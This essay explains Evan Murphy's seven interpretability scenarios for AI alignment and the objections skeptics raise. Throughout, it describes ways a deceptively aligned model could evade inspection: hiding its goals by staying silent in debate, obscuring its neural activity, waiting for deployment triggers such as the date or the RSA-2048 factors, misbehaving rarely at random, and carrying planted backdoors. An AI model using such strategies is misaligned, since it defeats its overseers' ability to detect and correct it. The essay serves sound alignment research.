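# Evan R. Murphy's Seven Scenarios for Solving AI Alignment with Interpretability, and the Skeptics' Case

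## What was Murphy's post trying to show?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Interpretability research, which older texts also call transparency research, tries to understand what happens inside a trained neural network. Interpretability matters to alignment because nobody writes a neural network's behavior by hand. Developers choose a design and an objective, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until its outputs score well. The developers can look up every weight and still not know why the network gives a particular answer. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalls that for decades the usual view was that nobody would ever know. He credits the researcher Chris Olah as one of the first to attempt a systematic program for opening the "black box".

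On 12 May 2022, Murphy published "Interpretability's Alignment-Solving Potential: Analysis of 7 Scenarios" on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked discussion sites where much alignment research first appears. In the post, he describes seven imaginary breakthroughs in interpretability and considers how much of the alignment problem each would solve. Murphy had worked as a software engineer at Google and startups for 11 years before turning to AI safety, and the project began as his final assignment for an introductory course.

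### Karnofsky's question

Holden Karnofsky was helping to run Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, when he wrote *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022). In it, he complained that a shortage of good research was holding up the cause he ranked highest, and that most of the questions worth answering were too vague and open-ended to investigate easily. *Interpretability Research for the Most Important Century* (Murphy, 2022), the series that contains the seven scenarios, takes up one question from his list: which "relatively well-scoped research activities" are most likely to be useful for alignment?

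The question reflected Karnofsky's complaint that much alignment research fitted easily into universities and company labs but did not aim at the hardest parts of the problem. Other research did aim at them, but even very intelligent outsiders could hardly understand its purpose. Funders could put a lot of money and people into research that was both aimed at the hardest parts and accessible to outsiders, but Karnofsky thought almost none existed. Murphy turned this into two properties that a line of research should have. It should be relevant to the hardest and most important parts of alignment, and new researchers should be able to learn it and contribute without first adopting an unusual worldview. The May 2022 post argues only that interpretability has the first property.

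The method also came from Karnofsky. He suggested imagining the best results each line of research could possibly produce, then asking how confident you would feel deploying a human-level AI whose safety rested mainly on those results. Studying best cases shows which research would be worth most if it succeeded, and what it would still leave unsolved.

Karnofsky's procedure had a second half, though, which was to work backward from the best case to the intermediate results one should expect along the way, and put probabilities on those. Murphy did only the first half, so most of his claims are about how much of alignment would follow if researchers achieved a particular result. Someone who thinks a scenario will never happen may still agree with him about what would follow if it did.

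### The four parts of alignment

Murphy divided up the problem so that he could say how much of it a breakthrough would solve. He took the division from Hubinger (2020), *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, scored every proposal on the same four questions.

Suppose a company trains an AI to run its help desk and uses customers' satisfaction ratings as the objective. *Outer alignment* is whether we would like a system that actually pursued high ratings. We might not, if flattery and needless refunds earn the best scores. *Inner alignment* is whether the trained system actually pursues high ratings, rather than something else that happened to go along with them during training. *Training competitiveness* is whether a leading developer could use the training method without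 losing its lead. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system can do the work people want advanced AI for. Hubinger included the last two because a plan to build nothing would be perfectly safe but wouldn't help anyone.

Murphy had sketched his own division before he returned to Hubinger's, with outer alignment, inner alignment and an "alignment tax" that combined the two kinds of competitiveness. He took the near match as some evidence that the parts were the right ones, but admitted that he might have half remembered Hubinger's from an earlier reading. That makes the evidence weak, though the argument depends little on it.

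Most of the vocabulary comes from inner alignment. A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, which may differ from the training objective. Similarly, a firm that pays its sales staff by signed contracts may, over the years, shape a salesman who plans his work with great skill, but toward a goal the firm never chose, such as beating the colleague at the next desk.

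Murphy worries most about *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Such a model would have a goal of its own, some understanding of what its trainers reward, and an awareness that they will modify it if it scores badly. Behaving well in training would then be the best way to protect its goal. Testing behavior may not distinguish this model from an honest one, because both act the same way until the tests stop.

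A *myopic* model cares only about the current training step or episode (one complete attempt at a task, such as a game). It should therefore have no reason to be deceptively aligned, which would mean behaving well now to gain something after deployment. Hubinger adds that checking that a model is myopic might be easier than detecting deception directly.

Another case is *suboptimality alignment*, where a model behaves well only because of an error or gap in its knowledge, and may stop when someone corrects that error or fills that gap. A dinner guest who doesn't steal the silver only because he thinks it is plated is aligned in this sense. Murphy concedes that his scenarios help least with this case.

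### The proposals that interpretability might rescue

Interpretability is a way of inspecting a system, so Murphy's scenarios also rely on several proposals for how to build one.

In *imitative amplification*, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, putting those to a model and assembling the answer. Hubinger writes the combined procedure as Amp(M), where M is the model. Developers train M to imitate Amp(M). This gives the person a better assistant, which improves Amp(M), and the training repeats. With unlimited data and perfect training, M would approach the fixed point of this process, a huge tree of people consulting one another. Because the tree consists only of people, there is some hope of making it safe, so Murphy considers this proposal the most likely to be outer aligned.

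*Approval-directed amplification* keeps the same loop but trains the model to produce answers that the assisted person approves of. The model may learn faster this way, because judging an answer is often easier than writing one. This training also rewards answers that merely look good.

In *debate*, two copies of a model argue before a human judge, in the hope that the honest side is easier to defend. Hubinger's version lets each debater inspect the other's internals and show the judge what it finds. *Market making*, a later proposal of his, trains one model to predict what a person will conclude about a question and a second to find arguments that would change that prediction. Training continues until no argument changes it.

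The remaining two give up some usefulness for safety. Developers of *STEM AI* would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use interpretability to check that it is not modeling anything else, especially people. With *microscope AI*, researchers would train a model to predict a body of data, verify that it is not pursuing goals, and then study its internals to see what it has learned. Humans would make the decisions themselves, without deploying an agent.

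### The argument

Put in order, Murphy's case has four steps:

1. Inner alignment is the hardest of the four parts, if one has to pick.
2. All 11 of Hubinger's proposals need tools for looking inside models before they become viable.
3. Good enough tools would therefore solve inner alignment, or much of it, for several proposals.
4. Some of those proposals already look promising on the other parts, so they might then work as a whole.

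Murphy treats the first step as a working assumption. He notes that proposals can also fail for other reasons. Microscope AI may be safe but not useful enough, while a system that learns by trial and error from a hand-written reward may be useful but not aligned. But as he reads the survey, nobody in 2022 could have made any of the 11 proposals inner aligned with even modest confidence. The gap remained after developers settled on a standard method. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes current practice as relying mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model on people's preferences between its answers. This improves surface behavior but gives little insight into whether the model has taken on the desired values or learned to imitate them.

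The second step looks like the most solid because it is a count, and Murphy explains in a footnote how he got the number. Some of the names need explaining. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding what it does. Reward modeling first learns from human feedback what to reward, and its recursive form lets trained models help the person giving the feedback. Ordinary adversarial training looks for inputs that make a model misbehave, but a deceptive model might misbehave only on an input that no tester can produce. *Relaxed adversarial training* instead searches over the model's possible beliefs about its inputs.

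| Murphy's reason for counting the proposal | Proposals |
|---|---|
| "Transparency tools" appear in its name | Reinforcement learning; narrow reward modeling; debate |
| It uses relaxed adversarial training | One version of imitative amplification; approval-based amplification; recursive reward modeling; two hybrids of amplification and reinforcement learning |
| Overseers inspect the model at intervals | The other version of imitative amplification |
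| Looking inside the model is the whole idea | Microscope AI |
| Tools check what the model is thinking about | STEM AI |

Three, five and three single cases do make 11. The arithmetic is right, but it supports less than it seems to.

Hubinger assembled these versions himself, and he warns readers not to assume that the proposals' inventors would endorse them. Most of the earlier literature had worked on outer alignment and neglected inner alignment, so he gave every proposal a component for each. In nine of the 11, the inner alignment component is the part of the name after "plus" or "with". He says outright that he added it to recursive reward modeling. The original proposal from DeepMind, Google's AI lab, mentioned feedback on a model's internal reasoning as an option but left it out of the basic design. The unanimity is therefore largely one researcher's opinion about how to repair 11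 proposals, not a conclusion that 11 teams reached separately.

The 11 proposals are also not very different from one another. Five are named as forms of amplification, and Hubinger calls recursive reward modeling effectively another. The five in the table's second row count only if relaxed adversarial training requires seeing inside the model. Hubinger argued in 2019 that it does, which is plausible because one can hardly search a model's beliefs without locating them. But this is a further premise, and it also comes from Hubinger.

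The best-known proposals of 2020 had no worked-out answer to inner alignment, and looking inside the model was the obvious candidate. That makes interpretability relevant to the hardest part of the problem, which is enough to satisfy the first property, but it does not make interpretability indispensable. Murphy hedges here too, saying that interpretability is likely necessary, "or at least" very valuable.

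A tool can also be necessary without being sufficient. Hubinger writes of his first proposal that inspecting a finished model would probably fail to catch a deceptive one, because the model would be working against the inspection. Murphy's argument therefore depends mostly on the third step, and the seven scenarios are his attempt to support it by spelling out how good the tools would have to be and what they would then make possible.

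The fourth step explains how he can credit interpretability with benefits it does not directly provide. Inspection tools don't improve a training objective, but if imitative amplification already has a good objective and lacks only a check on what training produces, adding that check makes the proposal usable. Interpretability helps performance competitiveness in mostly the same way. The benefit to training competitiveness is more doubtful, because inspection uses computing power and a developer might discard many models without finding one that passes.

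Murphy says throughout that interpretability alone won't solve alignment. He used to think this made it expendable, but changed his mind as he kept finding alignment proposals stuck on a problem that interpretability might solve.

### What the post takes for granted

Murphy assumes that advanced AI will come from scaled-up versions of systems not vastly different from the deep learning of 2022, a premise that alignment researchers call "prosaic". He grants that work on today's networks could be much less valuable if a very different kind of system got there first. He also assumes that interpretability will receive far more money and many more researchers than it had when he wrote. His optimism about each scenario depends on that growth, so slow progress on a small budget would not be clear evidence against his view. He mostly leaves aside misuse and the politics of coordination.

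Murphy gives no probabilities, either for individual scenarios or for interpretability as a whole. He wanted to include them, and said he was considering a later post that would trace the intermediate steps toward each scenario and estimate its odds. He held off because such estimates depend heavily on a scenario's exact wording, and he expected readers' comments to change the list. The next post he had already announced was to cover the second property, whether newcomers can easily join the work.

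Neither seems to have appeared. In March 2026 the page for Murphy's series still listed only the introduction and the seven scenarios. In April 2026 a list of Murphy's posts included an August 2022 piece on a supposed counterexample to debate and amplification and a December 2022 piece on testing language models for myopia, but no estimates.

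## How would each of the seven scenarios help?

Murphy lists the scenarios roughly from most ambitious to most attainable, though he says it is often unclear which of two would be harder to achieve. Each one assumes a tool that works more or less perfectly. Some scenarios contain others, so a tool built for one could also be used for another.

| Scenario | What the tool would do | Scenarios it contains |
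|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain any neural network fully | Presumably all the others |
| 2 | Detect a mesa-optimizer and read off its goal | 4; the strong version also contains 3 |
| 3 | Tell whether a model is lying | 4 |
| 4 | Verify that a model is myopic | None |
| 5 | Locate a model's beliefs about what it has observed | 4 |
| 6 | Detect whether a model is modeling humans | None |
| 7 | Read a model's beliefs about how training and deployment differ | None |

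Most of the tools would help by supplying the inner alignment check that Hubinger's proposals lack.

### Full understanding of any network

In scenario 1, researchers who have a network's weights can fully understand it in a reasonably short time. Murphy takes his account of "fully" from Olah, in *Interpretability*, a 2021 call for research proposals, which offers three possible tests:

1. Researchers have a theory of what every neuron does and can prove it layer by layer. If the theories about one layer are right, the weights must produce what the theories about the next layer predict.
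2. The theory explains every weight. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, the weights running from a wheel detector to a car detector should be positive only toward the bottom, because that is where cars have wheels.
3. Someone who knows the theory can write working weights by hand without consulting the original.

These tests apply to a single network or part of one. Olah thought researchers had roughly passed all three for curve circuits, which detect curves in images and have about 50,000 weights. He estimated that about 30 percent of InceptionV1's neurons had been reverse engineered. A general method for networks of any size was an "even more ambitious goal", and scenario 1 assumes researchers have reached it. Passing all three tests on one large model would still leave researchers well short of that goal.

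With such a method, inspectors could look directly for signs of deceptive alignment, or for a goal that only happened to match the training objective. They could catch a bad model early and save the cost of finishing its training, although the inspection might need a lot of computing power. They might also find inefficiencies in the model and improve its performance.

Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) describes one route to something close to this. Developers would design a network with separate parts for its knowledge of the world, its search for plans and its objective. They would inspect it to check that nothing had leaked from one part to another, and reward it during training for remaining easy to inspect. An overseer would then need to verify that the objective was right and that the other parts favored no particular values. The scheme relies on a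 conjecture that the most capable models will be coherent optimizers whose parts developers can separate this way.

A full explanation of a network should include whatever the other six tools look for, but this isn't certain. Researchers might know what every circuit computes and still not know which computations amount to believing something or intending to mislead. *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* treats connecting computations to beliefs and intentions as a significant open problem, and argues that until it is solved, even much better interpretability would not provide a reliable deception detector.

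### Reading a model's goals

Scenario 2 requires researchers to determine only whether a model is a mesa-optimizer and, if so, exactly what its objective is. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) coined the term and asked how such a model's objective would differ from the one its developers trained it on. In Scenario 2, the developers could simply compare the two.

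In the weak version of scenario 2, the tool identifies goal-directed agents and their final goals. If a model isn't an agent, the tool reveals little about what kind of system it is. In the strong version, the tool also identifies systems that steer toward some outcome without being agents, and shows which outcome. If a collection of rules of thumb drives the model, the tool lists them. It also identifies the intermediate goals that a model pursues as steps toward its final one. This would show when the model is lying, so the strong version includes scenario 3.

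Murphy thinks the weak version could be enough because he sees good reason to expect competitive advanced AIs to be mesa-optimizers, perhaps with their goals concentrated in one part of the network. If they are instead loose collections of rules of thumb, the weak version won't help much. In either version, he would start the checks early in training, before a model might learn to hide its goals.

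However, a tool that only rejects bad models leaves developers to discard them and train again, which could be expensive. If each training run had an independent one-in-twenty chance of producing an acceptable model, a careful developer would pay for 20 runs on average, while a rival who skipped the check would pay for one. This probably overstates the cost, because real developers would learn something from each failure and could abandon some runs early. But it shows why a better inspection tool can make training competitiveness worse.

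The other gap is suboptimality alignment, and its seriousness depends on what the model is mistaken about. Some models have a bad goal but behave well because they misunderstand how to achieve it. Reading off the goal catches these. But a model may also have the right goal for a bad reason. For example, it may have adopted the goal of obeying its operators because it wrongly believes they never make mistakes. The tool correctly identifies this goal and the developers deploy the model, but its goal changes when it sees an operator make a mistake.

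Developers could question such a model about its beliefs to check that it wasn't missing crucial facts. Murphy doubts that this would guarantee anything, and it is hard to see how it could, since the developers would have to know which facts mattered and may lack those facts themselves. Hubinger adds that a model might become deceptive just from having more time to think, and that hostile AI systems could search for circumstances that would make it deceptive. An overseer therefore has to verify how the model behaves now and how it would behave in every situation it might meet, and none of the seven scenarios fully solves this problem.

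### Reliable lie detection

In scenario 3, a tool can detect without error whether a model is lying in natural language. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by a team at the research organization FAR.AI, similarly defines a lie detection method as one that classifies whether a statement is a lie for a given model. The team also shares Murphy's hope that solving deception would reduce many risks at once and might provide tools for producing alignment.

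Murphy imagines finding a "neural tell" for lying. When a model reports something it knows, researchers might see activity in the part of the network that represents facts about the world. When it lies, they might also see activity in circuitry that it normally uses for fiction or hypothetical situations. To find the tell, researchers could train weak models to lie to one another, compare them with models cooperating on similar tasks, and then discard the models that lied. The method would depend on advanced models lying in the same way, which Murphy calls a major assumption.

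If developers can train a model that always passes the detector, they can ask it what its goals are and trust that the answer is honest. The answer may still be mistaken, or true but misleading, so they would need to ask many varied follow-up questions. Murphy thinks they could automate most of this questioning. The model may also refuse to answer, which is a more serious problem. Alignment researchers call the task of getting a model to reveal what it knows *eliciting latent knowledge*.

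Murphy uses debate to show when lie detection would solve this problem and when it wouldn't. Two copies of a model appear before a judge, who asks what the first copy's ultimate goal is. The second copy knows the answer because it is the same model. Both know that a perfect lie detector is checking everything they say.

Suppose first that the copies are myopic, meaning they care only about winning this debate. The first copy answers that its goal is to win the debate, and the detector confirms that this is honest. The second copy could contradict it only by lying, which the judge would notice, so it concedes. If the first copy had refused to answer, the second could have given the answer and won. Neither copy cares what the developers will do with the information after the debate, so the same incentive to win should lead them to reveal anything else the judge asks about.

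Now suppose the copies care about what happens later, and the first copy declines to answer. The second copy may answer for it and say that the first copy's goal is to win as many debates as possible. The detector confirms this, and the second copy wins. The judge has learned the goal and that the model isn't myopic.

But the second copy may decline as well, and then the debate ends in a stalemate. If both copies had a goal that the developers would train out of them if they discovered it, both would have reason to accept a stalemate to keep it hidden. The judge wouldn't learn about the goal, even though neither copy had lied. A lie detector can only check a model's statements, so an honest model can still hide a dangerous goal by not mentioning it.

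Murphy concludes that scenario 3 contains scenario 4, because the myopic debate looks different from both of the others. He argues that a myopic model will also answer questions about all its goals, which provides the strong version of scenario 2. The inference from a confirmed answer is sound, but the inference from silence is weaker because it assumes that a myopic model wants to win the current debate. Training might have produced a model with some other short-term goal, such as ending each conversation quickly, and that model might decline to answer too. Silence would be a good reason not to deploy a model, but it wouldn't prove that the model had long-term plans.

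If a model stayed silent, Murphy would retrain it until it either answered or became myopic, and would probably include questions about its goals in its training. This makes training more expensive. Honest answers may also be hard to use, since a real model might describe a messy collection of habits that happen to win debates, or reply that the question is confused. The method is designed for systems that answer questions, so it may not cover a model that controls a robot.

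### Verifying myopia

Verifying that a model is myopic would largely rule out deceptive alignment. Inspectors might measure how far ahead a model plans, or find the circuitry that sets how much it values later rewards compared with immediate ones.

The weak version of Murphy's scenario 4 verifies only *per-step* myopia, in which a model makes no plans beyond the current training step. The strong version also verifies *per-episode* myopia, in which a model may plan as far as the end of the episode. Hubinger expects per-step myopia to be easier to verify, because inspectors only have to find out whether the model plans over several steps, not whether those plans extend past the episode. The weak version would be enough for market making and approval-directed amplification, while debate, reward modeling and STEM AI need the strong one.

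Myopia helps outer alignment as well. Gaining power or avoiding shutdown usually pays off later, so a myopic model has little reason to do either. It also has little reason to disguise its neural activity, so other inspections would be easier. Developers would still need to verify myopia early in training, before a deceptive model could develop decoy circuitry that looked myopic.

A myopic model can still pursue the wrong short-term goal, although Murphy expects the damage to be smaller and easier to correct. It might also be less useful. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that acting competently over long periods requires thinking about them, and that nobody knows how to keep such thinking from becoming goal-directed. Murphy takes this seriously but suspects that market making and approval-directed amplification could be competitive anyway. He also reports an objection from Donald Hobson,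 who commented on his draft. A myopic model that believed in time travel might behave well until deployment, then take over the world, build a time machine and go back to raise its reward in the current episode.

### Searching beliefs instead of inputs

In scenario 5, interpretability provides the breakthrough that relaxed adversarial training needs. In this type of training, a second system, called the adversary, searches for unacceptable behavior by the model, and developers penalize the model for each case the adversary finds.

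Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who mentored Hubinger's work on the method, provides the standard example of an input that no adversary could produce. RSA-2048 is a very large number, set as a public challenge, that is the product of two primes nobody has published. Suppose a deceptive model behaves well unless its input contains those primes. The model can easily check a pair of numbers by multiplying them, but an adversary would have to factor RSA-2048 to trigger the bad behavior. No adversary can do this, so the model passes every test. If the model remains in use for long enough, somebody may publish the factors and they may appear in its input. This would show that the model is almost certainly no longer in training, and it would then misbehave.

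Hubinger points out that a model could also use a simpler signal, such as the date, to detect whether it was still in training. A condition that nobody knows to be possible would be a harder case than RSA-2048, because an overseer at least knows that the factors of RSA-2048 exist.

Christiano's solution is to let the adversary describe an input instead of producing it, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048." The developers can't show the model that input, so they have to work out from its internals what it would do. If they can find where the model represents what it has seen, they can search the beliefs it could hold there, such as having seen the factors, for any that would make it misbehave.

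They also have to choose how widely to search. Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, notes that searching only over whether the model believes it is raining would probably find nothing. A search that included strong evidence that humans wanted some alarming-looking behavior might flag a harmless model. Hubinger deals with this by giving each description a score:

P(the situation arises in deployment) × P(the model misbehaves, given that situation)

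A far-fetched situation then gets a low score even if the model would certainly misbehave in it. The highest score never exceeds the total probability of misbehavior, and equals it only when a single description covers every bad case. Some false alarms are also tolerable, as long as they don't make the method too resource-intensive.

Developers could use the same search to find and penalize beliefs that would lead the model to plan beyond the current episode. Scenario 5 therefore contains scenario 4, and Murphy thinks it might solve inner alignment as a whole. But Hubinger's analysis suggests that the approach works only if some model is both competitive and transparent enough to convince the overseer that it is safe. The overseer should distrust any model it can't see into, so even a good model would fail if it were too opaque.

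### Keeping people out of the model

In scenario 6, developers use a tool to detect whether a model is modeling humans, and they train the model not to. A model that knew little about people would be worse at manipulating them and at earning good ratings by exploiting raters' weaknesses. The weak version of the tool shows only whether the model is modeling humans, which Murphy considers quite achievable. The strong version also reveals the details of that modeling, so developers could allow a model to understand what people want while keeping it ignorant of their cognitive biases.

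A check on human modeling would mainly help STEM AI. Hubinger doubts that this proposal is outer aligned, because the best possible solver of technical problems would probably still have reasons to conflict with humans. The check might make it easier to prevent such a system from emerging in practice. The resulting AI could be extremely valuable for problems such as protein folding, but it couldn't help with alignment research, which requires thinking about humans. Hubinger worries that it might therefore produce technology that made advanced AI easier to build but no easier to align.

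Murphy also considers an AI that only answers questions and has no connection to the outside world. The detector would reduce the risk that the AI manipulates its users, but it could still break out by technical means, or a person could decide to release it.

It may be impossible to remove human models completely. The alignment researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant observed in 2019 that designing a transit system involves thinking about the people who will use it. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever wrote it.

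### Hiding the difference between training and deployment

In scenario 7, developers can read what a model believes about the situations it meets in training and in deployment. They could deploy it only in situations it can't distinguish from training, or they could train it until its beliefs about the two match. The first option limits the model's uses, and the second makes training more expensive.

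Either option could provide an *i.i.d. guarantee*, meaning that the model's training and deployment cases are independent draws from the same distribution. A deceptive model would then have no signal of deployment to wait for, such as the factors of RSA-2048. Murphy says this "effectively neutralizes" deceptive alignment, though a model could still have learned the wrong goal in some other way.

His own list of objections suggests that "neutralizes" is too strong. A model that can't tell when it has been deployed can misbehave at random, rarely enough that it has a good chance of getting through training. Hubinger estimates the risk with a simple probability model. Suppose an AI has behaved acceptably for *m* training steps and will run for *n* steps in deployment, with the same unknown chance of acceptable behavior at each step. If every value of that chance was equally plausible at the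 start, the probability of at least one unacceptable act in deployment is *n*/(*m* + *n* + 1).

After a million clean training steps, another thousand steps carry a risk of about 0.1 percent, but another million carry a risk of about 50 percent. The risks are almost the same for a deceptive model that chooses its rate of misbehavior to maximize its chance of surviving training and misbehaving later. The guarantee is therefore strong only while deployment is much shorter than training, which Hubinger considers a hard condition to meet. The odds improve considerably if irreversible harm requires several unacceptable acts instead of one.

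## Why do skeptics find the scenarios too optimistic?

Murphy argues that each scenario would be valuable if researchers achieved it. Skeptics' main objection is that researchers are unlikely to achieve it on advanced models before those models become dangerous. Murphy wanted to know whether interpretability deserves large investments of money and talent, which depends on the odds of success as well as its value. He concedes that his most promising scenarios need near-perfect versions of techniques that researchers had barely begun to develop.

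### Seven scenarios, but fewer chances

A list of seven breakthroughs can give the impression that interpretability has seven separate chances to succeed. It has fewer, because some scenarios contain others. If researchers can read off a model's goals (scenario 2), detect its lies (3) or locate its beliefs about what it has observed (5), they can also verify myopia (4), so:

P(4) ≥ P(2), P(4) ≥ P(3) and P(4) ≥ P(5)

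Scenario 1 presumably contains all the others, so it can't be likelier than any of them.

As an illustration, if each scenario had a 10 percent chance and all seven were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 percent. But scenarios 1, 2, 3 and 5 can't happen without 4, so the chance of getting at least one of the first five is the same as the chance of getting 4, which is 10 percent. That leaves at most three independent chances (4, 6 and 7), for a total of 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. If the same obstacles would defeat all three, the total is closer to 10 percent.

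This also means that some objections apply to more scenarios than they seem to. If decoy circuitry made myopia impossible to verify, for example, scenarios 1, 2, 3 and 5 would fail too.

The calculation assumes that Murphy is right about which scenarios include others. His claim that lie detection provides myopia verification depends on his interpretation of a debater's silence, which is open to doubt. If he is wrong about this, lie detection is a separate chance of success.

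### The obstacles Murphy lists himself

Murphy anticipated most of the technical objections. One is that even good interpretability may be inadequate. He writes that a lie detector with 99 percent accuracy would be impressive, but a 1 percent error rate might be too risky with an advanced AI that was trying to deceive people.

False alarms are also a problem. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 99 percent of lies and 99 percent of truthful answers, and developers run it on a million answers that contain 100 lies. It catches 99 lies but also raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. The developers could pass every alarm to a second detector. If it were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, about 98 lies and 100 false alarms would remain, which a team could check by hand. But the two detectors together would miss about two lies instead of one, and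 their mistakes might be related if both read the same internal activity.

Murphy replies that an imperfect detector could still change how people develop AI. It could provide strong evidence that models deceive, and without a reliable way to catch them, developers would have a reason to coordinate or to pursue safer designs such as myopic agents. This reply is sensible, but the benefit is smaller than solving inner alignment. Murphy leaves open whether several partly successful tools could add up to a solution.

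Models may also hide their own activity. Murphy thinks even a friendly AI might do this, in case someone with interpretability tools decided to change its goals or scrap it. It might think a random thought every few hundred milliseconds to confuse anyone inspecting it. He also cites Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that a saboteur can plant a backdoor in certain types of network that no efficient inspection will find. Developers could inspect models early, make them myopic, and reward them for staying easy to inspect, though he warns that a model rewarded this way might learn to game the measure.

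Paul Christiano (2021), in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, thought it might be extremely hard for a model to hide its thinking on its own initiative, and that careful researchers would probably notice it learning to do so. He was more worried that developers would cause the problem by training a model not to appear to think certain thoughts, which he expects would teach it to hide them. He wasn't sure any interpretability technique could withstand this pressure. This matters for scenarios 3 and 5, in which developers train against what the tool finds. A tool they used only for inspection would be under less pressure and could still give a warning.

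Networks are also hard to read because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Amodei, who argues for the field in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), explains that this lets a network represent more concepts than it has neurons. Murphy feared that forcing each neuron to have one meaning would make models uncompetitive. Researchers have since avoided the need to do so by using *sparse autoencoders*, which look for combinations of neurons that match a single concept, or *feature*. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the features found could be 3 percent of the total or less.

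Christiano doubts that neurons in powerful systems will have clear meanings, just as a transistor in a computer has no single meaning. He would rather have researchers replace part of a network with an algorithm they fully understand and check that it works equally well. Researchers had tried this with the curve detectors in an image classifier. Olah thought their work on these neurons had roughly passed his tests for full understanding. Switching the neurons off reduced the network's accuracy by 3.3 percent, and the handwritten replacement recovered only about half of the loss. Christiano called the result preliminary and expected more work to improve it, but he suspected that curve detectors were among the easiest parts to replace.

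Murphy's most general reason for hope is a comparison with neuroscience. In *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability*, Quintin Pope (2021) asks readers to imagine studying alien AIs with 1960s technology, unable to pause or copy them and limited to ten electrodes in each, all much larger than the circuits being measured. Neuroscientists worked under similar conditions, yet in 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner found regions of rats' brains where an electric current acted as a reward and changed the rats' behavior. Researchers studying artificial networks can read every weight and try any input, so Murphy expects them to do much better if they have enough money and talent.

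Pope draws a somewhat different conclusion, that developers could build powerful AI that is much easier to interpret than current systems. He suggests that brains may be easier to interpret than artificial networks of the same size, and that the brain results may be less impressive than they look. This conclusion is encouraging if developers are willing to change their designs, but less so if inspectors have to work with whatever design performs best. Finding a region that rewards a rat is also much easier than identifying a precise goal, which scenario 2 requires.

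Advanced AI may also use concepts that people don't have. Murphy's main hope here is *universality*, the conjecture that different networks learn many of the same features and circuits. Researchers could then build a library of them and reuse it, but he says nobody knows yet how far the conjecture is true. Christiano expects that people will often understand only one aspect of a neuron at a time. He hopes they can assemble a full explanation from the parts they do understand, but he doesn't claim to know that this will work.

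Even a good method may arrive too late for the models that matter, because the newest models often use designs that interpretability researchers haven't studied. Murphy expects some knowledge to carry over from one design to the next. To deal with the size of the largest models, he relies on Christiano's argument that researchers could automate the steps a person takes to understand a small part of a network, and that this would be efficient enough to apply to those models.

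Christiano therefore thinks the bottleneck is understanding small parts well. He would worry more about scale if researchers had explained many small circuits and the work wasn't getting any easier. The argument is plausible, but it depends on having a good procedure to automate, because automating one that explains only half of what a circuit does would produce many half-explained circuits.

The last obstacle applies only to lie detection, which relies on advanced models lying in the same way as weak ones. Researchers can't avoid this assumption by studying advanced models directly, because training those to lie would be dangerous. The usual tool would be a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) caution in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations rather than causes. A probe might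 therefore learn to detect something that merely accompanied lying in the weak models, such as the effort of inventing a story, and miss the lies of a stronger model that invents them easily.

Murphy cites progress in detecting lies from human brain scans as evidence that lie detection is possible. Pope says that some laboratory studies report 90 percent accuracy, which he doesn't really believe, and that even relatively pessimistic ones report about 75 percent. He had expected such methods to be useless. A detector that was right 75 percent of the time would still raise about 250,000 false alarms on the million answers above. The studies also compare people only with other people, so they don't show whether a signal found in weak minds would carry over to much stronger ones.

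### Critics of the wider claim

The best-known skeptics dispute broader claims about interpretability, not Murphy's list itself, so their arguments apply to his scenarios only by extension. The comment thread under Murphy's post was not available.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made his objection before Murphy wrote, in a September 2021 chat that MIRI published as an edited transcript. He predicted that Olah would get "far too little done far too late". He expected researchers to have an interesting picture of the patterns in one layer of a model when they needed to know whether the model was plotting to kill them. In the same remark, he called Olah exceptional in the field for working toward anything important at all.

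Murphy notes that this could be a reason to give up on interpretability or to spend much more on it, and he prefers the second reading. MIRI had said that Olah's style of research deserved all the money it could productively use. But more money helps only if researchers can turn it into results fast enough. Yudkowsky thought that even if a careful group built advanced AI first, someone else would build a dangerous version between three months and two years later.

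Peter S. Park (2022), in *The limited upside of interpretability*, argues that advanced AI may be inherently hard to predict. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every moment in between. Park calls a system *computationally irreducible* if it allows no such shortcut, so that the only way to learn what it will do is to let it run. He thinks ecosystems and brains are examples and that advanced AI will plausibly be another. If so, the most efficient way to predict what an AI will do in some environment is to run it there. Simple models can still make reliable predictions, but only limited ones.

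Park cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from the bottom up, as a warning. Almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted it within about a year, and he blames its failure on irreducibility. But Peter Dayan, the critic he quotes, objected to the project's timing, calling it "radically premature". Park also grants that researchers might understand a large network in detail given enough time and computing power. He responds to the neuroscience comparison by arguing that easier access to a network's internals would speed up the work only moderately.

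A reader named Erik replied that safety may need only limited predictions. Nobody can predict AlphaZero's next chess move without running it, but anyone who roughly understands how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might find that a model was checking whether it was still in training, and that its behavior depended on the answer. Erik seems right about most of Murphy's scenarios. Finding out whether a model plans beyond the current episode is much simpler than predicting what it will do next. Park's argument is stronger against scenario 1 and against solving suboptimality alignment, where an overseer must know how a model will behave in untried situations.

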